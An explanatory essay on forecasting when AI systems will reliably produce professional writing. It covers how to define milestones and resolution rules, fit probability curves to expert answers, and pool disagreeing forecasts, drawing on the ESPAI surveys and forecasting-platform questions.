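# Forecasting when AI systems will reliably do professional writing, and how to elicit expert probabilities for such milestones

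## What has to be defined before a date can be forecast

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of performance, called a milestone, and expressing the estimate as probabilities. Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, and others come from websites open to anyone. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users enter. Manifold users bet, mostly with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Writing is an attractive subject for such forecasts because many people earn a living by it and AI systems already produce it in bulk, but it has no natural endpoint. Beating the world champion is a clear milestone for a chess program, but no comparable event marks when a program becomes able to write a decent market report.

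The claim "AI can write professionally" is too vague to date. In October 2026, one editor might say it came true years ago and another that it is a decade off, even if they agree on every fact about what the systems do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about human-level AI to differing definitions. Even when they share a definition, people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A good definition won't make experts agree, but it will ensure that they are forecasting the same thing.

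### Five parts of a milestone

Before forecasting a date, forecasters have to define what kind of text the system writes, what standard the text must meet, who judges it, how often the system must succeed, and how much people may help. This invented *sample milestone* defines all five. Given only a brief and source material, a system writes 1,500-word reports for the trade press (magazines and websites that serve a single industry, such as shipping). In at least 95 of 100 consecutive commissions, editors who do not know who wrote the report would publish it after light copy-editing.

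Changing any one part of the definition gives a different event, usually with a different date. If the text is a novel, the system has to keep the plot and characters consistent over 80,000 words without source material to draw on. If it is a news story that requires phone calls, the date depends partly on whether people will talk to a machine, which has little to do with writing.

The sample milestone requires only that a report be good enough for a paying editor to accept. A milestone of "better than the magazine's best reporter" would presumably be reached later, perhaps much later. "Light" copy-editing still needs a measurable limit, such as thirty minutes of an editor's time and no factual corrections, so that people can agree on whether the milestone has been met.

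The choice of judge can matter as much as the standard. Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post* uses blind judges, the staff of the discussion site LessWrong, who "curate", or feature, selected posts. A post counts only if nobody had revealed its AI authorship when they picked it. Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024) makes the newspaper the judge of its own articles, because the event happens when the newspaper claims or acknowledges that an article is 100% written by AI. The newspaper could therefore print such articles for years without triggering the event if it never acknowledged them, or trigger it with a single bad article printed as a stunt.

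If commissions are independent, a system that writes a publishable report 95% of the time has only about a 62% chance of getting through 100 commissions with five failures or fewer. The chance is about 98% for a system that succeeds 98% of the time, and about 6% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A single run of the test therefore distinguishes reasonably well between systems that fail one time in ten and systems that fail one time in fifty. But a company that put the 90% system through twelve runs would have about an even chance of passing at least once, so whoever writes the test should say in advance which 100 commissions count.

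The forecast date also depends on how much human help the milestone allows. Language models generated most of the prose in a long review that RAND, a demanding publisher, accepted. But the lead researcher supplied structured outlines, and the team went through dozens of rounds of correction. Sarma and colleagues report fixing wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Every co-author then checked every reference. A milestone that allows this much help had been met by early 2026, at least for one report. The review falls far short of the sample milestone, which allows only a brief, some sources and a copy-edit.

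### Four events under one name

Arguments about AI and writing also tend to conflate four events: single success (a system does the task once), reliability (it does the task consistently), use (employers adopt it) and acceptance (readers or markets accept the result). The sample milestone is about reliability.

The same confusion also arises outside writing. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a forecasting company, gives the example of whether the robotaxi firm Waymo will "expand to London". That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. For AI in general, the gaps could be far longer. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They cite research on the electrification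 of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption, though they add that software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). On their account, a computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

For writing, it helps to define single success and reliability separately, because the gap between them can be very large. A system that writes a publishable report one time in twenty has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. Someone who posts that report online has honestly demonstrated a single success, but an editor who relied on the system would have to discard nineteen of every twenty drafts.

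The four events also need not happen in order. Use can come before reliability. RAND's researchers drafted with language models that still invented citations, because people were there to catch the errors. Acceptance can also come before reliability, and it depends on what readers know. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes the romance author Coral Hart, who produced more than 200 novels in a year with AI models, earned six figures and hides the AI use under her current pen names. Elizabeth Ann West, whose publishing house sells only AI-generated novels, told the Times that such books sell fine if the author conceals the AI. Both women have a business interest in AI writing (Hart also teaches classes in it), so these examples are weak evidence about the size of the market, but they are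 enough to show that a forecast needs separate dates for when readers accept AI writing and when they accept it knowing that AI wrote it.

Publishers are another audience. According to The Week's *When bots write books*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study found AI-generated text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon, up from 23% in 2023. Yet in 2026 at least two major publishers withdrew books because they suspected AI use. If a forecaster asks only when AI writing will "arrive in publishing", this evidence could be used to defend almost any answer.

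### From a loose claim to a resolution rule

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, as the deadline approached it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. They had not agreed on a *resolution rule*, the written test for deciding whether and when a forecast event has happened.

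A claim about AI novels leaves even more to define. In *Propel AI hands-on session*, Christopher Potts (2025) asked small groups at a Stanford workshop to score several statements about the future of AI from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). One was that by 2028 at least one novel "written by an AI" will have been on the New York Times bestseller list. Potts left space on the sheet for each group to revise the claim before scoring it.

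"By 2028" might mean before the year begins or before it ends. Those deadlines are twelve months apart, and the claim had less than four years to run.

"The New York Times bestseller list" is several lists, and the newspaper changes them. Publishers Lunch (2017), a book-trade newsletter, reported that the Times dropped its separate e-book charts in January 2017. Until that year the Times had also excluded e-books sold by only one vendor, which in effect shut out titles from Amazon's own publishing arm. A change like that could move the date of the first AI bestseller more than a better model would, and so could the choice of newspaper. H. M. Wolfe's novel *Daggermouth* spent months on USA Today's list, and academics who study AI writing put it among the self-published e-books with substantial AI-generated text, according to Annabaa's Arabic edition of an *Atlantic* article by Will Oremus.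 If Potts had named USA Today, forecasters might already be arguing over whether the claim had come true, and the argument would depend on detection software.

The phrase "written by an AI" is the hardest part to define. A trader on Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI* asked whether a book counts if a language model produced the text but a human's name is on the spine, and guessed that it does not. Terminator2, an AI agent, made this explicit in *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*, a Manifold market on nearly the same event as Potts's. Its rule requires the cover or title page to credit an AI as author or primary co-author by 31 December 2028. It allows a human editor but excludes a book that an AI ghost-wrote for a human author. The byline requirement alone is not very hard to meet. Amazon lists a language model as the author and three people as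 editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of poems that was among the evidence Potts offered his groups.

A different way to tighten the claim, which keeps Potts's novel and drops the byline, might read like this:

> The claim is true if a novel of at least 50,000 words appears on any New York Times fiction bestseller list on or before 31 December 2028, and its publisher or credited author states publicly, by 31 December 2029, that an AI system generated at least 90% of the published words. People may write the prompts and edit within the remaining 10%. If the newspaper stops publishing its lists, USA Today's list replaces them. An arbiter whom both sides name in advance settles any other question.

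Most of this follows Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, in which the site's staff ask question writers to define their terms, work through the edge cases and name a fall-back source. They also recommend the Clairvoyance Test of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitively whether the event happened. Potts's original wording fails because a clairvoyant who saw a romance written by a chatbot at number three under a human pen name would still not know what to answer.

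A more precise question can miss the event people care about. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can miss the uncertainty its author cared about. For example, a celebrity's joke novel with a chatbot named on the cover might satisfy Terminator2's rule, but we would learn little about machine fiction from it. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts on such platforms are probably too early, because concrete criteria narrow the target and narrower targets are easier to hit. For AI novels, the bias could well go the other way. If hiding a machine's authorship helps sales, any rule that requires a byline or an admission will date the event later than the first bestseller that a machine actually wrote.

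Potts's claim is also fundamentally about acceptance. It depends on book buyers, marketing and what authors will admit, so a trade-magazine publisher would learn very little from even a well-drafted version about when to expect reliable 1,500-word reports.

### Dates, probabilities and "never"

Once the event is defined, a forecast of its timing is a *distribution over dates*, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future date. Experts usually give only a few points on this distribution. For example, in October 2026 a hypothetical expert might say that the sample milestone has a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years, a 50% chance within 6 years and a 90% chance within 18 years.

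The 6 gives the *median date*, October 2032. The expert thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never. The expert is not predicting arrival in 2032 specifically, and should not be surprised by 2030 or 2037. The 2 and the 18 give *tail estimates*, dates at the edges of the distribution. The expert sees a one in ten chance that editors will have such a system by October 2028, which might matter more than the median to a magazine about to sign a five-year lease on a newsroom. The expert also sees a one in ten chance that editors still won't have one in October 2044.

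The spacing between the dates also shows how the expert spreads the probability over time. The expert puts 40% on the four years between the first two dates and 40% on the twelve years between the last two, which averages 10 percentage points a year in the earlier period and a little over 3 in the later one. The three points show only that the expert's probability of arrival by year 10 is between 50% and 90%, and a more precise figure requires fitting a curve through them.

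Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) provides such a distribution for the bestseller. With 98 forecasters, it gave a 25% chance of arrival by 27 November 2026, 50% by 17 March 2029 and 75% by March 2034. A distribution also gives the probability of arrival by any chosen date. With 99 forecasters, the same question had a median of 25 October 2029, which implies slightly more than a 50% chance before 2030. Metaculus' separate question on that deadline, *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020), stood at 52% at the time, so the two forecasts were consistent. At another time, the separate question stood at 60%.

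Whether such numbers deserve trust depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. If the invented expert were well calibrated and gave 10% and 90% dates for a hundred unrelated milestones, about ten would arrive before their 10% dates, about eighty between their 10% and 90% dates, and about ten later or never. A single outcome is very little evidence about calibration. The Manifold market on a book with a serious claim to AI authorship stood at 43% at one point, and Manifold settled it as "no" when 2025 ended. A forecaster who says 43% should expect "no" more often than "yes", so the traders may have been perfectly calibrated or badly calibrated.

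The milestone might never arrive, because development might stop or trade magazines might disappear before a system meets the test. The invented expert's last 10% covers both "after 2044" and "never", so it is worth asking for the probability of "never" separately. If the expert puts 4% on "never", 6% remains for a late arrival, and the cumulative probability of arrival levels off at 96%. An answer of 15% for "never" would contradict the expert's earlier answers, which gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2044, because the chance of the milestone ever arriving would be at most 85%. The Metaculus forecasters put 2.4% beyond 2099, with no way to tell how much of that was for a later arrival and how much was for "never". An expert who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date to give, so a questionnaire needs a box for that answer.

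## Turning a few stated probabilities into a distribution over dates

If twenty experts each give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% date for the sample milestone, the forecaster has sixty dates, many of which conflict. To turn them into a single distribution, the forecaster fits a curve to each expert's answers and then combines ("pools") the curves. Neither step adds information about AI, but both can change the resulting dates, in one published case by centuries.

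### Fitting a curve to one expert's answers

The curve is a cumulative distribution function, $F(t)$, the probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years. Statisticians have several standard families of such curves for waiting times. Three common ones have two adjustable numbers each:

- Log-normal: $F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$. Here $m$ is the median, $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.
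- Weibull: $F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape.
- Gamma: $F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(a)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{a-1} e^{-x}\,dx$, where $\theta$ sets the time scale, $a$ the shape, and $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

Two answers are enough to determine a distribution with two parameters. Suppose the invented expert gives the sample milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years and a 50% chance within 6, and nobody asks for a 90% date.

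For the log-normal, $m$ is 6. The 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so $\sigma = \ln(6/2)/1.28$, or about 0.86. The 90% point lies equally far above the middle, which on a logarithmic scale means multiplying by three again, so the 90% date is at 18 years.

For the Weibull, the two answers require $(2/\lambda)^k = 0.105$ and $(6/\lambda)^k = 0.693$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $3^k = 6.58$, so $k$ is about 1.71 and $\lambda$ about 7.4. The 90% date is then about 12 years. The gamma curve through the same two points has to be found numerically, and its 90% date falls in between.

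| Family | Arrival within 3 years | 50% date | Arrival within 10 years | 90% date | Still waiting after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 21% | 6 years | 72% | 18 years | 10% |
| Gamma | 20% | 6 years | 78% | 13.5 years | 3% |
| Weibull | 19% | 6 years | 81% | 12 years | 1% |

The families barely differ over the first six years, the period the expert's answers cover. Their probabilities that the milestone will still not have been reached in 2044 differ tenfold, because the expert said nothing about 2044 and the figure therefore depends on the choice of family. Asking for the 90% date fixes this. The expert in the earlier example gave 18 years, which happens to match the log-normal exactly. Probabilities beyond the last answer still depend on the family, and the log-normal reaches 99% only after 44 years.

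The families behave so differently in the tail because of their *hazard rates*. The hazard rate is the rate of arrival at time $t$ given that the milestone has not arrived before then:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

where $f(t)$ is the slope of $F(t)$. A hazard rate of 0.11 a year means roughly an 11% chance of arrival over the next twelve months. In the example, the log-normal's hazard rate is 0.11 at year 2, peaks at about 0.16 around year 5 and is back at 0.11 by year 18. The Weibull's starts at 0.09 in year 2 and keeps climbing, to 0.20 in year 6 and 0.43 in year 18. (A Weibull with $k$ below 1 would have a falling hazard rate, and one with $k$ equal to 1 a constant rate.) The gamma's also climbs, but it levels off at about 0.30.

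Choosing a distribution family means making an assumption about what a long wait would mean. Under the Weibull, if eighteen years pass without success, the chance of success in the nineteenth year is better than one in three. That might suit a project whose remaining work is visible to everybody and gets done steadily. Under the log-normal, a long wait is a sign that the task was harder than it looked. The log-normal seems the safer assumption for reliable professional writing, since nobody has a list of the remaining obstacles, but this is a judgement the expert may not share.

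### How a large survey fitted its curves

The best-documented use of these methods is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators first ran in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them estimated the probability that a milestone would arrive by a given year (*fixed-years questions*), and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability (*fixed-probabilities questions*). Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a gamma distribution to them.

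*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives two reasons to turn the raw answers into full probability curves. First, a probability for the year 2043 and a date for a 50% chance are different kinds of answer, and we can combine them only by turning both into curves. Second, the survey asks about a fixed number of years from the present, so each round covers different calendar years, and comparing rounds also requires curves.

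But a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three points, so in general it can't pass through all of them. ESPAI's fitting procedure chose the curve that minimised the squared errors,

$$L = \sum_i (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the respondent stated and $\hat{p}_i$ the one on the curve. Applied to the invented expert's full set of answers (2, 6 and 18 years), this procedure gives a curve with about 12% at year 2, 47% at year 6 and 93% at year 18. The 90% date on that curve is about 16 years, although the expert said 18.

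Some real respondents fared much worse. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve couldn't fit three points, it tended to fit two of them closely and neglect the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had put 90% on arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve put 99.98% there. Squared error treats this as a modest miss of ten percentage points. In odds it is enormous, because the respondent allowed a one in ten chance of a longer wait and the curve allows about one in several thousand. Adamczewski recommends the log loss,

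$$L = -\sum_i \left[ p_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1 - p_i) \ln (1 - \hat{p}_i) \right]$$

which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for over 15% of the responses he examined.

He also argues that a forecaster should override an expert's answers only with a strong theoretical reason to expect a particular family of distributions, and he knows of no such reason for the gamma distribution. His own analysis uses flexible curves that pass through every stated point. He has published the fitted curves, but the mathematics used to produce them is proprietary.

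The choice of fitting method made very little difference to the survey's combined result. Flexible curves, Weibull curves and the log loss each gave nearly the same pooled distribution as the original method. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable and outweighed the bad ones. This is reassuring for a survey of thousands in which everyone gives three points. It is less reassuring for a trade-magazine publisher who consults four experts, because one bad fit is then a quarter of the evidence, and it does not help with an expert who gave only two points.

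### Leaving room for "never"

All three families approach 100% eventually, so a forecaster who uses them unmodified has assumed that the milestone will arrive. If the expert gives a probability $q$ that it never does, the curve becomes

$$F(t) = (1 - q)\,G(t)$$

where $G(t)$ is an ordinary log-normal, Weibull or gamma curve for the date *if* the milestone arrives. $F$ then levels off at $1 - q$.

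Suppose the expert still says 10% within 2 years and 50% within 6, but also gives a 10% chance of "never". To make up for the missing 10%, the curve $G$ must pass through 11.1% at year 2 (10% divided by 0.9) and 55.6% at year 6. With a log-normal $G$, the chance of arrival within three years remains 21%. The chance of arrival by year 18 falls from 90% to 84%, and there is no longer a 90% date, because the total probability of arrival never reaches 90%. With a 4% chance of "never", the 90% date is about 21 years away instead of 18.

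This calculation assumes that the expert's 10% and 50% already allowed for "never". Some experts instead assume that the milestone will be reached and estimate only when. If this expert did, 2, 6 and 18 years are points on $G$, and the overall probabilities at those dates are 9%, 45% and 81%. The median date then moves from 6 years to nearly 7. The gap grows with $q$, so the questionnaire should state whether answers should allow for "never".

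### Pooling experts who disagree

Two invented experts disagree sharply about the sample milestone. Expert A gives a 10% chance of reaching it within 1 year, 50% within 2 years and 90% within 4 years. Expert B gives the same probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. A log-normal distribution fits each expert's three answers exactly.

One way to combine them is to average the years at each probability. The pooled 50% date is halfway between 2 and 20 years, so it is 11. Another is to average the probabilities at each year. At year 4, A's curve stands at 90% and B's at almost zero, so the pooled probability is about 45%. On a graph with years along the bottom, averaging years works horizontally and averaging probabilities works vertically:

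$$F_{\text{years}}^{-1}(p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i F_i^{-1}(p) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{prob}}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i F_i(t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts and $F_i^{-1}(p)$ is the date at which expert $i$'s curve reaches probability $p$.

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Expert B | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Averaging the years | 5.5 years | 11 years | 22 years |
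| Averaging the probabilities | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 31.5 years |
| Averaging the log-odds (explained below) | 4 years | 6.3 years | 10 years |

Averaging the years produces a forecast that matches neither expert's but has the same relative width as both. In all three forecasts, the 90% date is four times as far from today as the 10% date. The disagreement between A and B, the most obvious feature of their answers, therefore has no effect on the pooled forecast's relative width. The pooled curve puts 80% of its probability between 5.5 and 22 years from now, a period to which Expert A gives only a 3% chance.

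Averaging the probabilities preserves the experts' disagreement. The pooled curve is what someone should believe if they think either A or B is right but have no idea which. It rises quickly to 45% at year 4, reaches only 55% by year 10 because both experts consider arrival between those dates unlikely, and then rises again over the following decades. Its median of 6.3 years is a poor summary because trusting A slightly more or less than B would move it by years.

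Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two methods always give distributions with the same mean, and that averaging quantiles (here, the dates at given probabilities) always gives the smaller variance. For A and B, both pooled distributions have a mean of 12.7 years, but the standard deviation is about 7 years with averaged dates and 14 with averaged probabilities.

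A narrower forecast is better only if it is still calibrated. Averaging probabilities arguably makes forecasts too wide, since averaging the distributions of several calibrated experts gives one that is no longer calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared averaging probabilities with averaging quantiles on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists. Averaging quantiles did better, both where the averaged probabilities were overconfident and where they were underconfident.

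*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) finds the opposite, using 49 studies of expert judgement. Cooke tested whether the pooled forecasts in each study were calibrated. At the 5% level, he could reject calibration in 28 studies when he averaged the experts' quantiles, but in only 2 when he averaged their probabilities with equal weights. Chance alone would produce about 2 rejections if all the equally weighted forecasts were calibrated. A likely reason for the difference is that individual experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Averaging their dates preserves this fault, while averaging their probabilities partly offsets it because disagreement between the experts widens the pooled range.

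Results elsewhere are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review studies of electricity prices, where each method has sometimes done better, and one study of wave heights, where they tied. They propose averaging along a slanted line between the horizontal and the vertical, at an angle chosen from past data. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, let the angle vary along the curve, because in their forecasts of Covid deaths one method could be better in the tails and the other in the centre.

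Nobody can tune an angle for the sample milestone, because tuning requires repeated outcomes, such as weekly Covid deaths, and the milestone will happen at most once. The choice has to rest on which of the tested cases it resembles, and Cooke's expert-judgement studies look closer than the economic survey. Economists forecasting next year's growth presumably share most of their data and differ by a point or two. AI experts often differ by a factor of ten in the number of years they predict, and the choice of method matters most when disagreement is that wide. This modestly favours averaging probabilities.

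### Medians and log-odds

Very large answers can also distort an average of years. In the 2023 ESPAI data, the median answer for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 70 years. According to Adamczewski, the mean was about 784,000 years. A handful of respondents who meant "practically never" had raised the mean by typing enormous figures.

Taking the median answer avoids this. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey of expert opinion, reported its results that way: the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median also removes the choice between horizontal and vertical. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, showed that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the probabilities at each date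 gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates at each probability. If the expert with dates of 2, 6 and 18 years joins A and B, that expert is in the middle either way, so the pooled dates are 2, 6 and 18. If B then changed 40 years to 4,000, nothing would happen to them. (With only two experts the equivalence fails, because the "median" of two numbers is their average.)

Hora and colleagues also found that the median is better calibrated than the average of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI researchers, who read the same papers and react to the same product launches.

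A more practical objection is that the median discards minority views. Suppose two members of a panel of five agree with A and three agree with B. Averaging their probabilities gives a 36% chance of arrival within four years, but the median is about 0.1%, the same as it would be without the two early forecasts.

The other common proposal is to average log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The forecaster averages the logarithms of the experts' odds and converts the result back to a probability, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The two methods differ noticeably when probabilities are small. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The average probability barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the probability from averaging log-odds drops from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

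Whether that is an improvement depends on why the expert said 0.1%. If the expert has good evidence that the other lacks, a method that gives nearly the same result for 1% and 0.1% wastes it. Averaging log-odds also has the advantage that forecasters can pool the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence and get the same result, as long as the evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor. But the expert who said 0.1% may just be overconfident. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the answer is the plain average, 5.5%.

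Averaging log-odds gives a strange result for A and B. The pooled dates are about 4, 6.3 and 10 years, a narrower range than with any other method in the table. The pooled curve puts 80% on the period between year 4 and year 10, although each expert gives that period slightly less than 10%. At year 4, A's odds are 9 to 1 in favour and B's are nearly 700 to 1 against, so B's odds outweigh A's in the average. At year 10, A's odds are the more extreme and outweigh B's.

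But the figure of 700 to 1 for year 4 comes from the log-normal's lower tail. B gave only three dates, the earliest at year 10. Averaging log-odds gives the most influence to the part of each curve that the expert did not supply. The method makes much more sense for a single yes-or-no question on which every expert has stated a considered probability.

The method fails on the ESPAI data. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value makes the pooled odds zero or infinite. Many respondents also typed 0% or 100% themselves. At least a quarter of the pooled forecasts put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 100%, which led one commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, to doubt that these people were experts. Adamczewski tried capping the extremes before pooling.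 He found that averaging the probabilities directly gives roughly the same result as averaging log-odds after raising every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%. He considers that much capping extreme, since the survey had asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

### How far the published dates move

ESPAI asked about human-level AI in two ways: when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. For each question, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the gamma curves, and they published 50% dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski's alternative uses flexible curves, takes the median, and pools the answers to both questions with equal weight.

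| Analysis | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method (as Adamczewski computed it) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Most of the table's shift in the date for human-level AI, from 2047 to 2073, comes from mixing in the occupations question rather than from better statistics. When Adamczewski applied his curves and the median to each question separately, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones. Changing the curve or the average won't settle whether the two questions belong in one pool, because that depends on what respondents thought the questions meant.

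The method of pooling does matter away from the middle of the distribution. Adamczewski compared the mean and the median for both questions and for four single occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. In all six cases the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it, because a minority who expect rapid progress raise the mean early on and a minority who expect very slow progress hold it down later. On the occupations question, most respondents' curves are close to 100% by 2500, but enough are still low to keep the mean below 80% until 2843. That date is meaningless as a forecast, but it suggests that a substantial minority barely expect the event at all.

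Adamczewski thinks switching to the median has a large effect on the numbers, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". He is much more confident that surveys should show the spread of opinion, which a single pooled curve cannot show. The middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

He also asks people to give two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of the 50% date alone. The summary of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, for example, gives the survey's results as 2047 and 2116, with no range around either. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey. Seven reported a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

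### When a decision depends on the tail

Suppose someone is deciding in October 2026 whether to start a three-year training course in trade journalism. The log-normal distribution fitted to the invented expert's answers gives a 21% chance that the sample milestone arrives before the student graduates, even though the expert's median of 6 years falls three years after the course ends.

The median alone doesn't determine this probability. Another expert might also say 6 years for the 50% date but put the 10% date at 4 years instead of 2. The log-normal through those answers gives a chance of only about 1.4% within three years, so the first expert sees roughly fifteen times as much risk to the student as the second. The 21% is a starting point for estimating the chance that the graduate finds no work. That chance is presumably lower, because the 21% covers only whether such a system exists by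 graduation, and magazines might take years to adopt it.

The choice of distribution makes little difference to the estimate for year 3. The Weibull gives a 19% probability by then and the gamma gives 20%. They are close because both are fitted to the expert's probabilities of 10% by year 2 and 50% by year 6, and year 3 falls between those dates. A student who wanted to be certain could ask the expert for the probability by year 3.

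Pooling experts' forecasts is a much bigger problem. If the student consults A and B instead, averaging their probabilities gives a 39% chance of arrival within three years. Averaging log-odds gives about 3%, and averaging the years gives less than 1%. A student who saw only the last figure would enrol without hesitation, even though one of the two experts puts the chance at 77%.

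## Experiments on how to word the question

Fitting and pooling both take the experts' answers as given, but an expert may answer differently if the question is worded differently, even if the two versions seem to mean the same thing. Survey designers can measure this by giving each version to a random half of the respondents. If the halves are large, they hold much the same opinions on average, so a big gap between their answers must come from the wording.

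### Naming the year or naming the probability

ESPAI contains a large comparison of question wordings. Grace writes in *FAQ*, an account of the survey's methods, that respondents took random paths through the questionnaire, but each was asked about either fixed years or fixed probabilities throughout, to reduce confusion. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, so selective skipping can't explain a gap of decades between forecasts.

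In 2023, 1,714 respondents were asked when machines could do every task. Those asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022 that forecasts were later when the survey fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

The effect is already there before anyone fits a curve. These are the median raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski published:

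| Years from the survey | Probability when the survey named the probabilities | Probability when the survey named the years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

Asking for the probability of a milestone by a given year, rather than the year it reaches a given probability, doubles the predicted wait, from 5 years to 10 for a 10% chance and from 20 years to 40 for a 50% chance. The effect also appears for single occupations. When the survey asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year that probability would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier.

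Nobody has established why the wording changes the answers. Respondents may take a list such as 10, 20 and 40 years as a sign of what range is reasonable, so that someone who would have written "5 years" spreads the probability over the whole list. Or a request for a 10% date may prompt people to imagine an early arrival, which then pulls their other dates forward. A survey could test the first explanation by showing different respondents different years.

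In *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee concludes that respondents don't seem to be answering from a self-consistent model of the future. Adamczewski similarly attributes some of the wide spread in answers to sensitivity to wording rather than disagreement between experts, and says a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He still combines the question formats because he thinks a usable forecast requires it.

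When two wordings produce different forecasts, only outcomes can show which wording is more accurate. Fixed-years questions may produce dates that are too late, fixed-probabilities questions may produce dates that are too early, or both may be wrong in the same direction. The wording that is more accurate for one milestone might be less accurate for another.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's other large comparison changes the event itself, or at least its description. Besides the 1,714 people who received the tasks question in 2023, another 774 received the one about every *occupation*, which has produced much later dates in every round:

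| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports its two dates and says AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of those invited responded.

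The direction of the gap is surprising, because the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

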